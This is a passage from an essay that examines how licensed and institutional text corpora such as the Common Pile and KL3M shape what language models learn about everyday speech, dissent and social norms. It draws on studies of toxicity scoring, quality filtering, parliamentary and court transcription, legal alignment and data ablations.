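Levendowski's own opening example supports this objection. In 2013 Google released word2vec, a tool that represents words by the contexts they appear in, and a set of representations learned from Google News articles. In 2016 researchers at Boston University and Microsoft found that these representations completed the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". The articles were recent and professionally edited, so the sexist association did not depend on older writing such as Victorian novels. Google had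 also licensed some of its news from agencies after one of them sued.

The other reply to Levendowski is that openly licensed text is no longer mainly old. Kandpal and colleagues estimate that about half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later. But they left out sources without reliable dates, including the court opinions and most of the old books. They also measured the raw collection, which was mostly code, and a model would learn little about changing attitudes to marriage from recent code.

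The training mixture is firmer evidence that the text is mostly recent. Out-of-copyright books make up only 2.1% of it, and even counting every patent, court opinion and British parliamentary debate as old would bring the total to just under a tenth. KL3M is probably recent too, since companies began filing electronically on EDGAR only in the 1990s. The worry about age therefore no longer holds for these two corpora overall.

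Reliance on old text remains a serious problem for some subjects. The old books contain about 21 billion tokens, more than four times as many as the transcribed speech, and probably include most of the fiction. A model trained on this mixture would have plenty of recent text about databases and kidney disease, but it might depend heavily on novels written before television to learn how husbands talk to their wives in private.

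### Scoring old text for harm

Testing the worry about old prejudices directly requires a corpus of old texts. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) examined 13 collections from Common Corpus, a multilingual body of public-domain text. At the time, most of the corpus's texts came from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The 13 collections were mostly books and newspapers, in nine languages.

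They had Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, score two million passages for five kinds of harm:

- bias about race or origin;
- bias about gender or sexuality;
- religious bias;
- bias about disability;
- violence and abuse.

Each score ran from 0 to 3. A passage that mentioned a stereotype objectively could still score 0. A passage scored 1 if it implied a bias and 2 if it expressed one clearly but not aggressively. It scored 3 if it openly promoted hatred or the superiority of one group, argued persuasively for a stereotype, or called for violence.

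Most passages scored 0. For the four kinds of bias, generally fewer than 5% of passages scored above 0. Scores for violence were higher, partly because the models that Arnett and colleagues tried flagged almost any description of a violent event. Between 0% and 3% of passages received the worst score, depending on the collection.

These rates are lower than many would expect of nineteenth-century newspapers, but they don't show that old text is safer than the web, because Arnett and colleagues didn't score web text on the same scale. They also set a high bar for the worst score and told the model to judge the attitude expressed rather than the mere presence of slurs. They chose and adjusted the scoring method by comparing its results with human judgements of only about 15 passages.

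The scores measure only what is on the page. A newspaper would lose no points for never printing a letter from a servant. A book that assumed a daughter would leave school to keep house would also lose none, unless the scorer recognised the assumption as bias. The low rates are therefore evidence that old books are not full of hatred, but much weaker evidence about whether a model would absorb their ideas of who matters and what is normal.

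Arnett and colleagues made their own scoring system because existing ones scored old text inaccurately. They tried a toxicity classifier that other researchers had trained on recent web text to estimate how offensive a passage is. On a scale from 0 to 1, it gave 0.99 to Bible verses about clean food and tithes, and 0.97 to a French text about inscriptions on church bells. The French text had long stretches in capitals and many scanning errors. The classifier also gave a high score to a passage that mixed advice on managing railway workers, an advertisement for baking powder and news of the census, probably because of the phrase "fear, hate and strike" and the word "army".

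The classifier had learned which features go with abuse in modern comments. Capital letters often mean shouting there, but in a badly scanned book they may be a heading or an inscription. Archaic grammar hardly appears in such comments, so the classifier had little basis for judging it. Simple lists of forbidden words fail for a similar reason. Arnett and colleagues found many uses of "bitch" in one set of old newspapers, all referring to dogs or other animals.

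This matters for the Common Pile because Kandpal and colleagues ran toxicity classifiers trained on modern online comments over several of its sources, including pre-1929 books, court opinions and the Ubuntu chat. Their filters together removed about 9% of the pre-1929 books. They don't report how many of those books they removed for toxicity and how many for scanning errors or duplication, so the classifiers may have removed few of them. The published totals also don't show whether the classifiers removed racist pamphlets or sermons.

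Arnett and colleagues preferred to delete as little as possible. They trained a small classifier on Llama's scores to sort the corpus, and added up each passage's five scores. They left passages with low totals unchanged. Llama wrote content warnings for passages with middling totals, and rewrote those with totals of 7 or more in a similar style without the offensive content. When a passage contained only a hateful belief, the rewritten version sometimes argued the opposite.

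Rewriting offensive text may well make a model less likely to insult people, but it also makes the corpus a worse record of what people once believed. A model trained on the result could wrongly learn that nineteenth-century newspapers sometimes attacked racism in places where they had promoted it. Content warnings avoid this problem because they leave the original words in place and add a modern judgement.

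### Quality filters and whose writing they favour

Developers filter web text too, and some of their filters make it resemble institutional text. A common method is to choose examples of good writing, train a classifier to tell them from random web pages, and keep the pages that resemble the examples. OpenAI did this for GPT-3 (2020). Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the filter from its published description to see whose writing it favours.

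Gururangan and colleagues trained a classifier to separate text labeled as good from random web pages, and it did so with 92% accuracy. The good examples came in equal amounts from Wikipedia, a large collection of books, and web pages linked from popular Reddit posts. Although ordinary users could choose the Reddit links, most of what they linked to was professional writing. In the open copy of the Reddit-linked dataset used for the classifier, mainstream news was the largest part, and 1% of websites supplied 75% of the documents.

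They then needed one broad type of writing by people from many different places, so they collected 910,000 articles published between 2010 and 2019 in the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. They used the filter to estimate the probability that each article was high quality, and matched the schools to census and education data to see which communities' articles scored well.

School articles scored lower than professional news. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 percentage points higher than those about food, after adjusting for length and pronouns. Pieces that used "I", "we" or "you" scored 5 points lower than those that didn't. This difference is small, but those words are hard to avoid when people say what they do or approve of.

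Schools in richer, more urban and better-educated places also scored higher. Each effect was modest after Gururangan and colleagues adjusted for the others. A school's average score was one point higher for each doubling of home values, each 14-percentage-point increase in the urban share of the county's population, and each 17-percentage-point increase in the share of local adults with degrees. But the effects add up. By these estimates, articles from a school in a wholly urban county, where 80% of local adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000, would score about 13 points higher than those from a school of the same size and type in a wholly rural county, where 20% have degrees and a typical home costs $100,000.

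The study by Gururangan and colleagues is good evidence of the direction of the bias but weaker evidence of its size. Together, the measured differences between schools explained only 14% of the variation in their average scores, so a rural student's article could easily score higher than an urban student's. The schools weren't a random sample, since they all used the same website template. The study also measured scores, not how many articles a developer would have discarded.

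A developer might reply that the filter picks out better writing, and that children in rich towns get more help with theirs. Gururangan and colleagues tested this claim against three other measures of quality.

- News: the filter gave similar scores to articles from factually reliable and unreliable outlets.
- Exam essays: among 12,100 essays for an English-language test, the examiners' grades had little to do with the filter's scores, while the question the student had answered mattered enormously. Essays about advertising did far better than essays about travelling in a group, which tended to draw on personal experience.
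- Literature: Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored below fan fiction.

The filter seems to have measured how much a text resembled news and reference books, which is close to what its designers had trained it to do. KL3M uses a still narrower standard. Bommarito and colleagues score documents by how far their punctuation, line lengths, repetition and similar features depart from values calculated from good legal sources, so that developers can drop the outliers. This may remove little except garbled scans from a corpus of official documents, but it would probably exclude much ordinary writing if someone used it to select forum posts.

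*AboutMe* (2024), by Lucy and colleagues, extends this kind of test from student newspapers to the wider web. They ran common filters over pages on which people and organisations describe themselves, which gave some idea of who had made each website. Some quality filters selected more by topic than by quality, and programs meant to keep only English missed English text from some parts of the world. English writing from Lagos, for example, may therefore be removed from a corpus before its quality is assessed.

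### A list of forbidden words

The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, shows how much text simple rules can remove. Google researchers made it from one copy of the public web, taken in April 2019. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the corpus at several stages of cleaning to examine what the cleaning had removed.

C4's English pages shrank from 1.4 trillion tokens to 198 billion, mostly because of rules about form that were meant to remove menus, error messages and other debris. One rule deleted every line that didn't end in a punctuation mark such as a full stop, and another deleted pages with fewer than five sentences. People often leave out the final full stop in casual messages, so C4 would have lost a remark like "of course I crossed, it was midnight" if someone had posted it without one.

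The last step removed any page containing even one word from a blocklist of "dirty, naughty, obscene" and otherwise bad words. This removed about 8% of the remaining pages but 21% of the tokens, so the removed pages were, on average, more than three times as long as those kept. Longer pages have more chances to include a forbidden word, so the filter can remove a long discussion because one participant swears.

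Dodge and colleagues found that only 31% of a sample of the pages removed by the word list were largely sexual. The list disproportionately removed writing in African American English and writing about gay, lesbian and transgender people, and pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were among the most likely to be removed. Some of the removed text was surely pornography or abuse. But a page where gay men discuss their own lives may contain the same words as a page that insults them, and the list treated both alike. The remaining text about a minority could then come disproportionately from outsiders who write about it politely.

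Even before considering what the filters removed, C4 was less of a people's corpus than its origin suggests. The website that contributed the most text was Google's patent database. Wikipedia, large newspapers and publishers of open-access research were also among the top 25. About half of a sample of pages came from computers in the United States, while India had only 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03%. (The location of a computer is a rough guide to where a writer lives, since many foreign sites rent space in America.)

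The gap between licensed and web text therefore depends partly on how developers filter the web text. A lightly filtered web corpus is very different from KL3M. A web corpus selected for its resemblance to Wikipedia, books and news is more like the Common Pile, although it still draws on far more writers. Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that the Common Pile contains little text from personal blogs or about hobbies and sport. They ran a quality classifier on its openly licensed web pages but set the threshold extremely low, so it should have removed mainly junk.

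Dodge and colleagues tested a question-answering model built on one that Google had trained on C4. They asked it 294,000 questions that forced a choice between people of two ethnicities, such as which of two women was a bad driver, but gave no basis for choosing. The model tended to link "Jewish" with good qualities and "Arab" with bad ones. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab".

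That gap was 7.5 percentage points in the corpus as a whole and 4.5 points in articles from *The New York Times*, but articles from Al Jazeera, the Qatari broadcaster, had no gap. A developer would therefore get a different picture of Arabs depending on which news archive it licensed, even though both are professionally edited.

The match between text and model is suggestive, but it concerns only one pair of groups, and the model had received further training on question-answering datasets. To test whether the wording in C4 caused the model's answers, Dodge and colleagues would have had to change that wording and retrain the model.

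## How institutions record dissent, everyday speech and unwritten norms

An audit can measure how much parliamentary debate or court testimony a corpus contains, but not how closely the text matches what people said. Someone wrote down that speech under an institution's rules about what belongs in a record. Much of what people think is never written down, either because they had no reason to record it or because they had a good reason not to.

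### Speech in parliament

The Common Pile includes debates from Hansard, the official report of the British Parliament. Hansard's editors still follow a definition a parliamentary committee drafted in 1893, as Alexander (2023) explains in *Speech in the British Hansard*. They cut repetitions and correct obvious mistakes but must leave out "nothing that adds to the meaning of the speech".

In *The Hansard Hazard* (2007), the linguist Sandra Mollin compared Hansard reports with recordings. The editors had dropped hesitations, unfinished sentences and remarks about the situation rather than the subject. They had also moved members' vocabulary and grammar "towards more conservative and formal variants" (quoted in *A Parallel Corpus of Translationese*, 2015). Alexander reports that Mollin and an earlier researcher, Stef Slembrouck, found that contractions, "going to" as a future tense and "you"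 meaning people in general tend to disappear. Alexander, who has watched the reporters at work, says they often delete "I think" and "I believe" unless the phrase seems to express how the member really sees the matter.

In an invented example, a member says, "I mean, I think you just can't go paying a builder in cash, can you?" and Hansard might print "People cannot pay a builder in cash." The member takes the same position in both versions, but the spoken one appeals to a norm that all the listeners supposedly accept, while the printed one could be a statement of tax law. A model trained on many such reports could learn members' positions quite accurately, but would learn less about how firmly they held them or whether they expected everyone to agree.

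Reporters also leave out much of the heckling, because they include an interruption only if the member who is speaking responds to it. Transcribers in other parliaments edit some disagreements heavily. *The ParlaSpeech Collection of Automatically Generated Speech and Text Datasets* (2024) matched more than 5,000 hours of recordings in three Slavic languages to official transcripts, but the matching left out these and other heavily edited passages.

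Outright censorship of Hansard is rare in peacetime. Feldman (2025), in *Unfit for Hansard?*, found only a few cases, such as a shouted obscenity removed on the Speaker's orders in 2008. In 1966 the Chancellor of the Exchequer struck out words that farmers might have found insulting, and the Speaker had them restored. An MP who called another a "fat-arsed twit" in the 1970s apologised, but the insult remains in the record.

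Nineteenth-century volumes are much less reliable. Until 1909, Hansard usually reported ministers and former ministers in full and in the first person, but condensed other members' speeches in the third person (Hiltunen, Räikkönen and Tyrkkö, 2020, *Investigating colloquialization in the British parliamentary record*). An 1888 contract let the publisher cut a speech to a third of its length. An obscure member's objection to a bill might therefore survive only as a few sentences in someone else's words.

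The Finnish parliament's records office, by contrast, keeps some regional and social variation, on the principle that a transcript should be neither more nor less fluent than the speech. *Written representation of spoken interaction in the official parliamentary transcripts* (2023), by one of the office's editors, explains that the editors still remove stammers and self-corrections because these could make a speaker look incompetent in print. They also replace some spoken grammar with written forms. *Finnish Parliament ASR corpus* (2022) gives the example of the everyday *me mennään* ("we go"), which becomes *me menemme*.

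Under the Parliament of Australia's *Hansard Mission Statement*, reporters transcribe committee witnesses more or less word for word, even when their words are ungrammatical. For debates in the chamber, Kotze's *Salient differences between Australian oral parliamentary discourse and its official written records* compares recordings with the official text from 1946 to 2015. The official text used more formal and conservative language throughout, but the gap narrowed over time. A developer who wants text closer to speech could therefore favour recent debates and committee hearings without a new licence.

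### Testimony in court

Members of Parliament can ask for corrections. A witness in an American court usually depends on whatever the court reporter took down.

*Testifying While Black* (Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues, 2019) tested how well Philadelphia court reporters transcribe African American English, a dialect with its own grammar and pronunciation. The researchers recorded nine native speakers reading sentences taken from real speech. Many of the sentences had features of the dialect, such as "he be working", which means he usually works. The researchers played 83 sentences to each of 27 working court reporters, about a third of the city's official pool. The reporters heard each sentence twice, transcribed it, and tried to paraphrase it in "classroom English".

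All the reporters were supposed to be 95% accurate, but none of them was. On average, they got 82.9% of the words right and transcribed 59.5% of the sentences without a mistake. They correctly paraphrased only a third of the sentences. In 31% of the 2,241 transcriptions, the errors changed who did something, what they did, or when or where. One reporter heard "he don't be in that neighborhood" and typed "We going to be in this neighborhood", an error that might destroy an alibi.

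The sentences were dense with distinctive grammar and came without context, so ordinary testimony may be easier to transcribe. But the reporters said the recordings were clearer than what they usually hear in court. In a summary of the study, Jones and Kalbfeld attributed much of the problem to training, because certification tests mainly use the speech of lawyers and judges. Black reporters did not do significantly better than white ones.

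Hansard's edits make everyone sound more formal, whereas these errors in court transcripts are likely to be worst for the people who speak least like judges. The errors can also spread, because appeal judges rely on the transcript and quote it in their opinions, which make up a good part of the court records in licensed corpora. A model could not tell from such an opinion that the witness had said something else.

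### Whose disagreement makes the news

News reports can also leave out dissent, because journalists depend on institutions too. In 1990 the political scientist W. Lance Bennett proposed that journalists "index" the range of opinions in the news to the range that officials and legislators express. His main example was *The New York Times*'s coverage of American funding for the Contras, rebels who were fighting the left-wing government of Nicaragua. The paper published plenty of criticism while Congress resisted the funding, and much less once Congress stopped resisting, although polls showed that most Americans still opposed it.

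Daniel Hallin's *The "Uncensored War"* (1986), a study of American reporting on Vietnam, divides opinions into three spheres. Journalists treat views in the sphere of consensus as common sense and feel no need to quote an opponent. They quote both sides in the sphere of legitimate controversy, which contains the usual arguments between political parties. They ignore views in the sphere of deviance, or report them as a curiosity or a threat. Opinions can move between spheres, and Hallin argued that coverage of the war became more critical largely because politicians had begun to disagree about it in public.

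Journalists state consensus views as plain facts, attribute controversial ones to named people, and mostly let opponents describe deviant ones. A language model could learn these distinctions from their writing, which would make it good at predicting which views a newspaper treats as respectable. But if a third of the public held a view that no prominent politician defended, the model might well misclassify it as a fringe opinion.

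News reports on protests often concentrate on clashes and damage, quote the police, and include little about what the protesters want. Media researchers call this pattern the "protest paradigm". In a 2019 study of Texas newspapers, Danielle Kilgo and Summer Harlow found that protests against anti-Black racism and for Indigenous rights received more of this treatment than protests about health or the environment.

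Indexing is only a tendency. Scott Althaus, who studied television news before and during the Gulf War of 1991, found that journalists reported a good deal of criticism without waiting for Congress to raise it. Much of the evidence concerns foreign policy, where reporters have few sources outside government, whereas they can ask anyone about rents or schools. The range of official opinion also varies between countries. More than a dozen parties sit in the Dutch parliament, so even if Dutch reporters indexed their stories perfectly, the newspapers that GPT-NL's developers licensed would contain a wider range of opinion than Bennett found in a two-party system.

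### What people say offstage

Some people deliberately keep their dissent out of the record. In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), the political scientist James Scott called the open dealings between the powerful and their subordinates the "public transcript". The "hidden transcript" is what each group says when the other isn't listening. Scott began the book with an Ethiopian proverb about a wise peasant who "bows deeply and silently farts" when the great lord passes, an act of dissent that an official record would show as deference.

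Hidden transcripts sometimes get into archives. In the 1930s, the US government's Federal Writers' Project paid writers to interview more than 2,000 people who had been enslaved. The interviews are everyday speech collected by an institution, and they are free to use. But the interviewers were mostly white, and many of the people they interviewed were poor and lived under segregation.

In *After the Fact*, the historians James Davidson and Mark Lytle describe how two of the interviewers spoke to the same woman in Charleston, Susan Hamlin. She told a white interviewer, whom she seems to have taken for someone from the welfare office, that her former owner had been a good man. She told a Black interviewer about savage whippings and families separated by sales. A reader who had only the first interview might conclude that she remembered slavery fondly. A model trained on the whole collection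 would learn from both kinds of account, but far more of the interviews it saw would have been conducted like the first.

Powerful people also have hidden transcripts, since ministers, judges and executives say things in private that they leave out of speeches, rulings and annual reports. This material sometimes becomes public through leaks, memoirs, lawsuits or investigations, as the Enron emails did.

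### Dissent that institutions preserve

Institutional text records disagreement as well as agreement. In 1896 the US Supreme Court upheld racial segregation in *Plessy v. Ferguson*, and Justice Harlan's lone dissent appeared in the same official reports as the majority's opinion. The Court took his side on school segregation 58 years later. Dissents are now routine at the Court, and courts of appeal often explain at length why a lower court was mistaken. Hansard prints the opposition's speeches next to the government's. Training on such text would expose a model to many careful arguments, which often state the other side's best points fairly.

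How much dissent a corpus contains depends on the country. Dutch courts and the Court of Justice of the European Union keep their judges' deliberations secret and publish no dissents. A model trained only on their rulings might wrongly learn that European judges almost never disagree.

Public comments on proposed regulations come from a wider group, since anyone may send one in the United States, but they aren't a fair sample. Jason and Susan Yackee (2006) examined about 1,700 comments on several dozen federal rules and found that businesses had submitted more than half. Comments may also be fake. The Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its 2017 proposal to repeal its net neutrality rules, and New York's attorney general later found that about 18 million of them were fake. A developer who added the comments that the Common Pile leaves out would gain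 many real objections, along with a large number of form letters.

When a town lowers its speed limit, the minutes show which councillors voted against it. The file may contain objections from a haulage firm and a resident, and if a driver contests a fine by arguing that the signs were unlawful, a judge may analyse the argument in detail. All these objectors have a recognised right to be heard, and they address somebody who could change or overturn the decision. They argue in terms that an official can act on, such as cost, safety or procedure.

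Other drivers think the new limit is silly and ignore it. If the police catch them, the record will show the offence but probably not their opinion of the limit. Someone who jokes about the limit at work leaves no record, and neither does someone who slows down but resents it. These people may greatly outnumber the ones who wrote to the council. A model could learn the best arguments against the limit from the file, but it would learn little about how unpopular the limit was.

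### Customs that nobody needs to record

Some drivers flash their headlights to warn others of a speed trap. No official guide recommends it, and those who do it rarely explain why. The practice still appears in American court records because Michael Elli, a Missouri driver, sued the city of Ellisville after police stopped him for it. In 2014 a federal judge barred the city from prosecuting drivers who flash their lights. The case describes the custom clearly but doesn't show how many drivers follow it or what they think of those who don't.

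Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme (2013) called this sort of gap "reporting bias". How often people write about something is a poor guide to how often it happens, since they tend to leave out what readers already know. In a huge collection of web text, Gordon and Van Durme found "murdered" far more often than "blinked", and "was late" far more often than "was punctual". Web text has this bias too, so adding forum posts to a corpus wouldn't remove it.

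Language models can partly correct for reporting bias. Vered Shwartz and Yejin Choi (2020) found that models judged common but rarely mentioned events to be more plausible than raw counts of the text would suggest. But they also overestimated very rare events, which made that part of the bias worse.

Court records have a stronger version of the same bias, because people go to court with disputes. In a survey published in 1981, Richard Miller and Austin Sarat asked American households about grievances involving at least $1,000. Out of every 1,000 grievances, 718 led to a complaint to the other side, and 449 became disputes because the other side rejected at least part of the complaint. People consulted a lawyer in 103 cases, and 50 ended up in court. Court files would therefore cover one grievance in 20, and would leave out occasions when nobody had a grievance, such as when a landlord returned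 a deposit promptly.

The cases that do reach court may also give the wrong idea of the norm. Robert Ellickson, a law professor, studied disputes over stray cattle among ranchers in Shasta County, California, for *Order without Law* (1991). In parts of the county, the law made landowners bear the cost if a neighbour's cattle damaged their unfenced land. Residents generally thought a decent cattle owner should make up for the damage anyway, and they settled nearly all these disputes without a lawyer. Someone who had read only the statutes and judgments would have predicted their behaviour badly.

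Ellickson's book is also institutional text, though, as are thousands of studies in which anthropologists and sociologists describe unwritten rules. Open-access articles of this kind can give a model explicit descriptions of rules that forum posts would only imply. But coverage is limited, because researchers study only the customs they find interesting enough, and few of the papers in the Common Pile's largest research collection are about sociology.

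### Where people write customs down

*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes et al., 2020) is a large collection of everyday norms based on 104,000 short descriptions of situations, none of them from law reports. About 30,000 came from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask strangers who was in the wrong. Another 32,000 came from a Reddit confessions forum, 30,000 from very short stories that other researchers had paid people to write, and 12,000 from the advice column Dear Abby. Paid workers then wrote 292,000 rules of thumb about these situations, including one that it is rude to run a blender at five in the morning.

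Dear Abby is an exception, an edited newspaper column almost entirely about everyday norms. A developer with a newspaper contract could obtain columns like it. Old etiquette manuals are free to use. Emily Post's *Etiquette* of 1922 states many customs that people normally leave unsaid, though it describes good manners in households with servants.

Daniel Yudkin and colleagues (2025) analysed 369,161 dilemmas from Reddit's "Am I the Asshole?" forum and 11 million comments on them. The most common dilemmas were about what people owe each other in a relationship, for example as friends or relatives. Dilemmas involving dishonesty drew the most condemnation. A corpus limited to licensed institutional text would contain some cases like these, mostly from divorces and contested wills, but few about everyday lapses such as a sister forgetting a birthday.

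The forum records approval and disapproval directly, and readers often disagree, so a model could learn something about how opinions are distributed as well as which one is most common. But people post there when they are unsure or want vindication, and they may leave out whatever makes them look bad. Some stories are probably invented. Older people are also underrepresented. In a 2021 Pew Research Center survey, 36% of American adults under 30 said they used Reddit, compared with 3% of those aged 65 or over. Yudkin and colleagues checked their results with a sample of 510 people chosen to resemble the US population, and concluded that the findings held beyond Reddit. This check is reassuring about the kinds of dilemma Americans face, but it is much weaker evidence about how retired people, or people in other countries, would judge them.

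### Law as a record of shared values

Nay (2022) would object that an opinion's popularity on a forum is a poor reason to treat it as a society's value. In *Law Informs Code*, Nay argues that developers should use law to teach AI systems what people value, and that law is the most legitimate source available. Surveys, paid judgements about ethical situations and developers' own beliefs all lack an authoritative way of combining people's preferences, which a democracy has in elections and legislation. If people disagree about what a law requires, a court can settle the question and publish its answer.

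Legal text is also useful because it records judgements about particular actions in particular circumstances. Nay describes public law as a source of such judgements, or values "ascribed to state-action pairs". A negligence ruling, for example, might describe a wet floor, a shop that put up no sign and a customer who fell, and then explain whether the shop took reasonable care. "Reasonable care" is a standard, which is deliberately vaguer than a rule so that people can apply it to situations no legislator foresaw. To apply it, judges and juries have to consider what sensible people ordinarily do. Law therefore includes some unwritten norms, though as judges understand them.

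This is a good argument for including law in a training corpus, and Nay doesn't propose training only on law. It is less persuasive about how well law reflects what people value. Nay concedes that law partly reflects political power and combines citizens' preferences imperfectly, and these flaws may be large. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) studied 1,779 American policy questions and found that average citizens' preferences had almost no independent effect on the outcome after accounting for the preferences of affluent citizens and organised interest groups. Critics reply that average and affluent Americans usually want the same things, so average citizens often get their way regardless.

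Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) make a more modest claim in their survey of this field, *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*. They want AI systems to follow the legal rules that would bind a person in the same position, so an AI system marketing a product would not commit fraud. They call this a "lower bound", to be combined with other approaches, and accept that law will sometimes give incomplete guidance.

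Most of what Reddit users argue about is above that lower bound. It is legal to forget a birthday, and usually legal to break a promise to a friend. Yet legal text contains more than legal rules. In *Yania v. Bigan* (1959), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania considered the case of a man who had allegedly watched another drown in a trench on his land. The court held that he had "no legal, although a moral, obligation" to attempt a rescue. A system built only to obey the rule would learn that it could stand by, but training on the whole opinion would also expose a language model to the judge's assumption that a decent person should help.

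Law can also lag behind public opinion or move ahead of it. New York made adultery a crime in 1907 and repealed the law only in 2024, long after prosecutions had become rare. The US Supreme Court struck down bans on interracial marriage in 1967, a year before a Gallup poll found that only 20% of Americans approved of such marriages. A corpus of court opinions also includes those that later courts overruled, although Nay calls public law an "up-to-date" source. Kolt and colleagues suggest giving systems access to regularly updated legal databases while they are in use. That would help a system find the current rule, but it wouldn't change what the model had learned from the old opinions in pretraining.

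Someone also has to decide whose law to use. Kolt and colleagues list several candidates, including the law where the developer is based, where the user lives, or where the system's actions affect someone. The choice would matter to the man by the trench, because most American states impose no general duty to rescue a stranger, while in Germany failing to help in an emergency can be a crime. Germans and Americans probably disagree about whether he should have helped much less than this difference in law suggests.

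## Training experiments that change only the text

Missing text matters only if a model can't learn the same thing from the text that remains. To find out, researchers run data ablations, in which they train models of the same design and size on different text, using about the same number of tokens, and then give them the same tests. A large difference in scores almost certainly comes from the text. A small difference may be chance, since two training runs on the same text also produce slightly different scores.

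Training is expensive, so most ablations use models far smaller than the chatbots people use. Most also measure ability, using multiple-choice questions with a single right answer, which questions about norms often lack.

### Company filings against the web

Kandpal and colleagues trained a separate model on each of several corpora, including KL3M and the mixture they made for Comma. Each model had 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on 28 billion tokens. They also trained models on three corpora that contain unlicensed text. The Pile combines 22 sources, including academic papers, code and legal text. OSCAR is lightly filtered web text. FineWeb is also web text, but its makers chose the filters by testing which produced the best models.

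The comparison between KL3M and FineWeb is the closest of these to a direct test of institutional text. KL3M is almost all company filings and government documents, while FineWeb consists of web pages. Three of the seven tests that Kandpal and colleagues used have some connection with everyday life:

- HellaSwag presents a short passage and four possible continuations. In an example from *HellaSwag* (2019), the paper that introduced the test, a woman is chasing a dog to give it a bath, and the right continuation is that she gets the dog wet and it runs away again.
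- PIQA describes a practical task and offers two ways of doing it, only one of which makes sense.
- SocialIQA describes a social situation and asks about somebody's motives, reactions or next step, with three answers to choose from. In one example, a woman spills the food she has just cooked all over the floor, and the right answer is that she will want to mop up.

| Training text | HellaSwag (chance 25%) | PIQA (chance 50%) | SocialIQA (chance 33%) |
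|---|---|---|---|
| KL3M | 29.9% | 58.2% | 38.0% |
| Comma mixture | 39.9% | 65.8% | 39.4% |
| The Pile | 35.8% | 66.8% | 38.2% |
| OSCAR | 40.8% | 69.7% | 39.7% |
| FineWeb | 48.2% | 73.4% | 40.3% |

On HellaSwag, the KL3M model scored only 5 points above random guessing, while the FineWeb model scored 23 points above it. The gap on PIQA was almost as large. These differences are much too large to be due to chance, so a model trained mainly on company filings does learn less about everyday tasks such as washing a dog or fixing things around the house.

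Licensing probably doesn't explain why the model trained on the Comma mixture scored lower than the FineWeb model on HellaSwag. The Pile contains plenty of copyrighted text, but the model trained on it did worse than the Comma model. OSCAR and FineWeb both come from the open web, yet FineWeb beat OSCAR by seven points, while OSCAR beat the Comma mixture by only one. On this test, the choice of web filter made more difference than the choice between licensed text and lightly filtered web text. The Comma mixture also matched FineWeb on school science questions and narrowly beat it on MMLU, a test of 57 academic and professional subjects.

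HellaSwag also favours models trained on certain kinds of text. Its passages come from video descriptions and WikiHow, a website of practical instructions. WikiHow's licence forbids commercial use, so the Common Pile's rules exclude it, but a web corpus may contain some of the pages the questions came from. Kandpal and colleagues cite later research which found that HellaSwag scores depend most on how well a corpus covers subjects such as personal blogs, tutorials, hobbies and sport.

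*Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025), which uses HellaSwag as a case study, points out that such a test fails to measure common sense if its passages are nonsensical or if a model can pick the right ending without reading the passage. These flaws would make the scores harder to interpret, but they wouldn't obviously favour web text.

### Why the social scores are so close

The KL3M model trailed the FineWeb model by 18 points on HellaSwag but by only 2.3 on SocialIQA. The smaller gap doesn't show that institutional text describes social life almost as well as the web does, because all the small models scored close to guessing on SocialIQA. Its usual test set has about 2,000 questions, so sampling error alone could easily shift each score by a point.

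SocialIQA is also insensitive at this model size. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on different kinds of web text. Between 2 billion and 100 billion tokens of training, no model's SocialIQA score rose by more than about three points. If fifty times as much training changes scores so little, a different corpus could hardly change them much more.

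Larger models give better evidence, because their scores are well above chance. Comma has 7 billion parameters and its first version trained on a trillion tokens, both the same as LLaMA, a 2023 model from Meta that used unlicensed web text. Comma scored far lower than LLaMA on HellaSwag (62.6% against 76.2%) but slightly higher on SocialIQA (50.8% against 50.3%). On SocialIQA it also beat four other models of about the same size and amount of training compute, which scored between 46.9% and 49.7%. The second version of Comma went through the same mixture twice, and its HellaSwag score rose by less than two points, which suggests that the missing knowledge wasn't in the text.

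LLaMA's developers used a different training recipe as well as different text, so comparing it with Comma doesn't isolate the effect of the text. Kandpal and colleagues also trained Comma in a few other ways, which gives some idea of how much the recipe matters. In one run, they spent the first third of training mainly on patents and old books, the second on the standard mixture, and the last on their preferred sources. That model scored 48.6% on SocialIQA, compared with 50.5% for a similar run that used the standard mixture throughout. Rearranging the same licensed sources therefore changed the score by 1.9 points, more than the half-point between Comma and LLaMA.

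Still, it would be surprising if Comma had matched all these models after learning much less about ordinary motives and reactions. A model can probably learn about these from many kinds of text, since novels, medical papers and court opinions all reflect the assumption that people who spill food usually clean it up.

But SocialIQA measures only a small part of what a model could learn about norms. It has no questions about whether guests would think less of a host who left the mess on the floor, or whether older guests would mind more than younger ones, and it gives no credit for knowing that people disagree. The test is still hard enough for current models of this size. People get about 85% of the questions right, while Qwen3, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 36 trillion tokens, scored 55% in the same comparison.

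Comma's training may also have prepared it for some of the test questions. Half a per cent of its training mixture consists of example tasks that researchers wrote to train or test language models. One source of these tasks is Moral Stories, a dataset in which paid writers state a norm and then describe how the same person might follow it or break it. Another is ATOMIC, a collection of everyday events with their likely causes and effects, which SocialIQA's makers used as a starting point for their questions.

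Kandpal and colleagues trained another small model without the example tasks to check whether they gave the mixture an unfair advantage. Removing them raised the SocialIQA score from 39.4% to 39.8% and lowered the HellaSwag score from 39.9% to 37.6%. The example tasks therefore don't seem to explain the social score, but the check is weak because models of that size score about the same on SocialIQA whichever corpus they are trained on. Anyone using Comma to study what a model infers about norms from institutional text would still need to remove Moral Stories, because it states the norms outright.

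### One register at a time

KL3M and FineWeb differ in many ways, including subject, age, country and style. Myntti and colleagues isolated one of these differences by sorting English web pages into registers and training a model on each. They sorted the pages with an automatic classifier that linguists had developed for the whole web. They chose a lightly cleaned corpus because heavy cleaning might have removed more of some registers than others.

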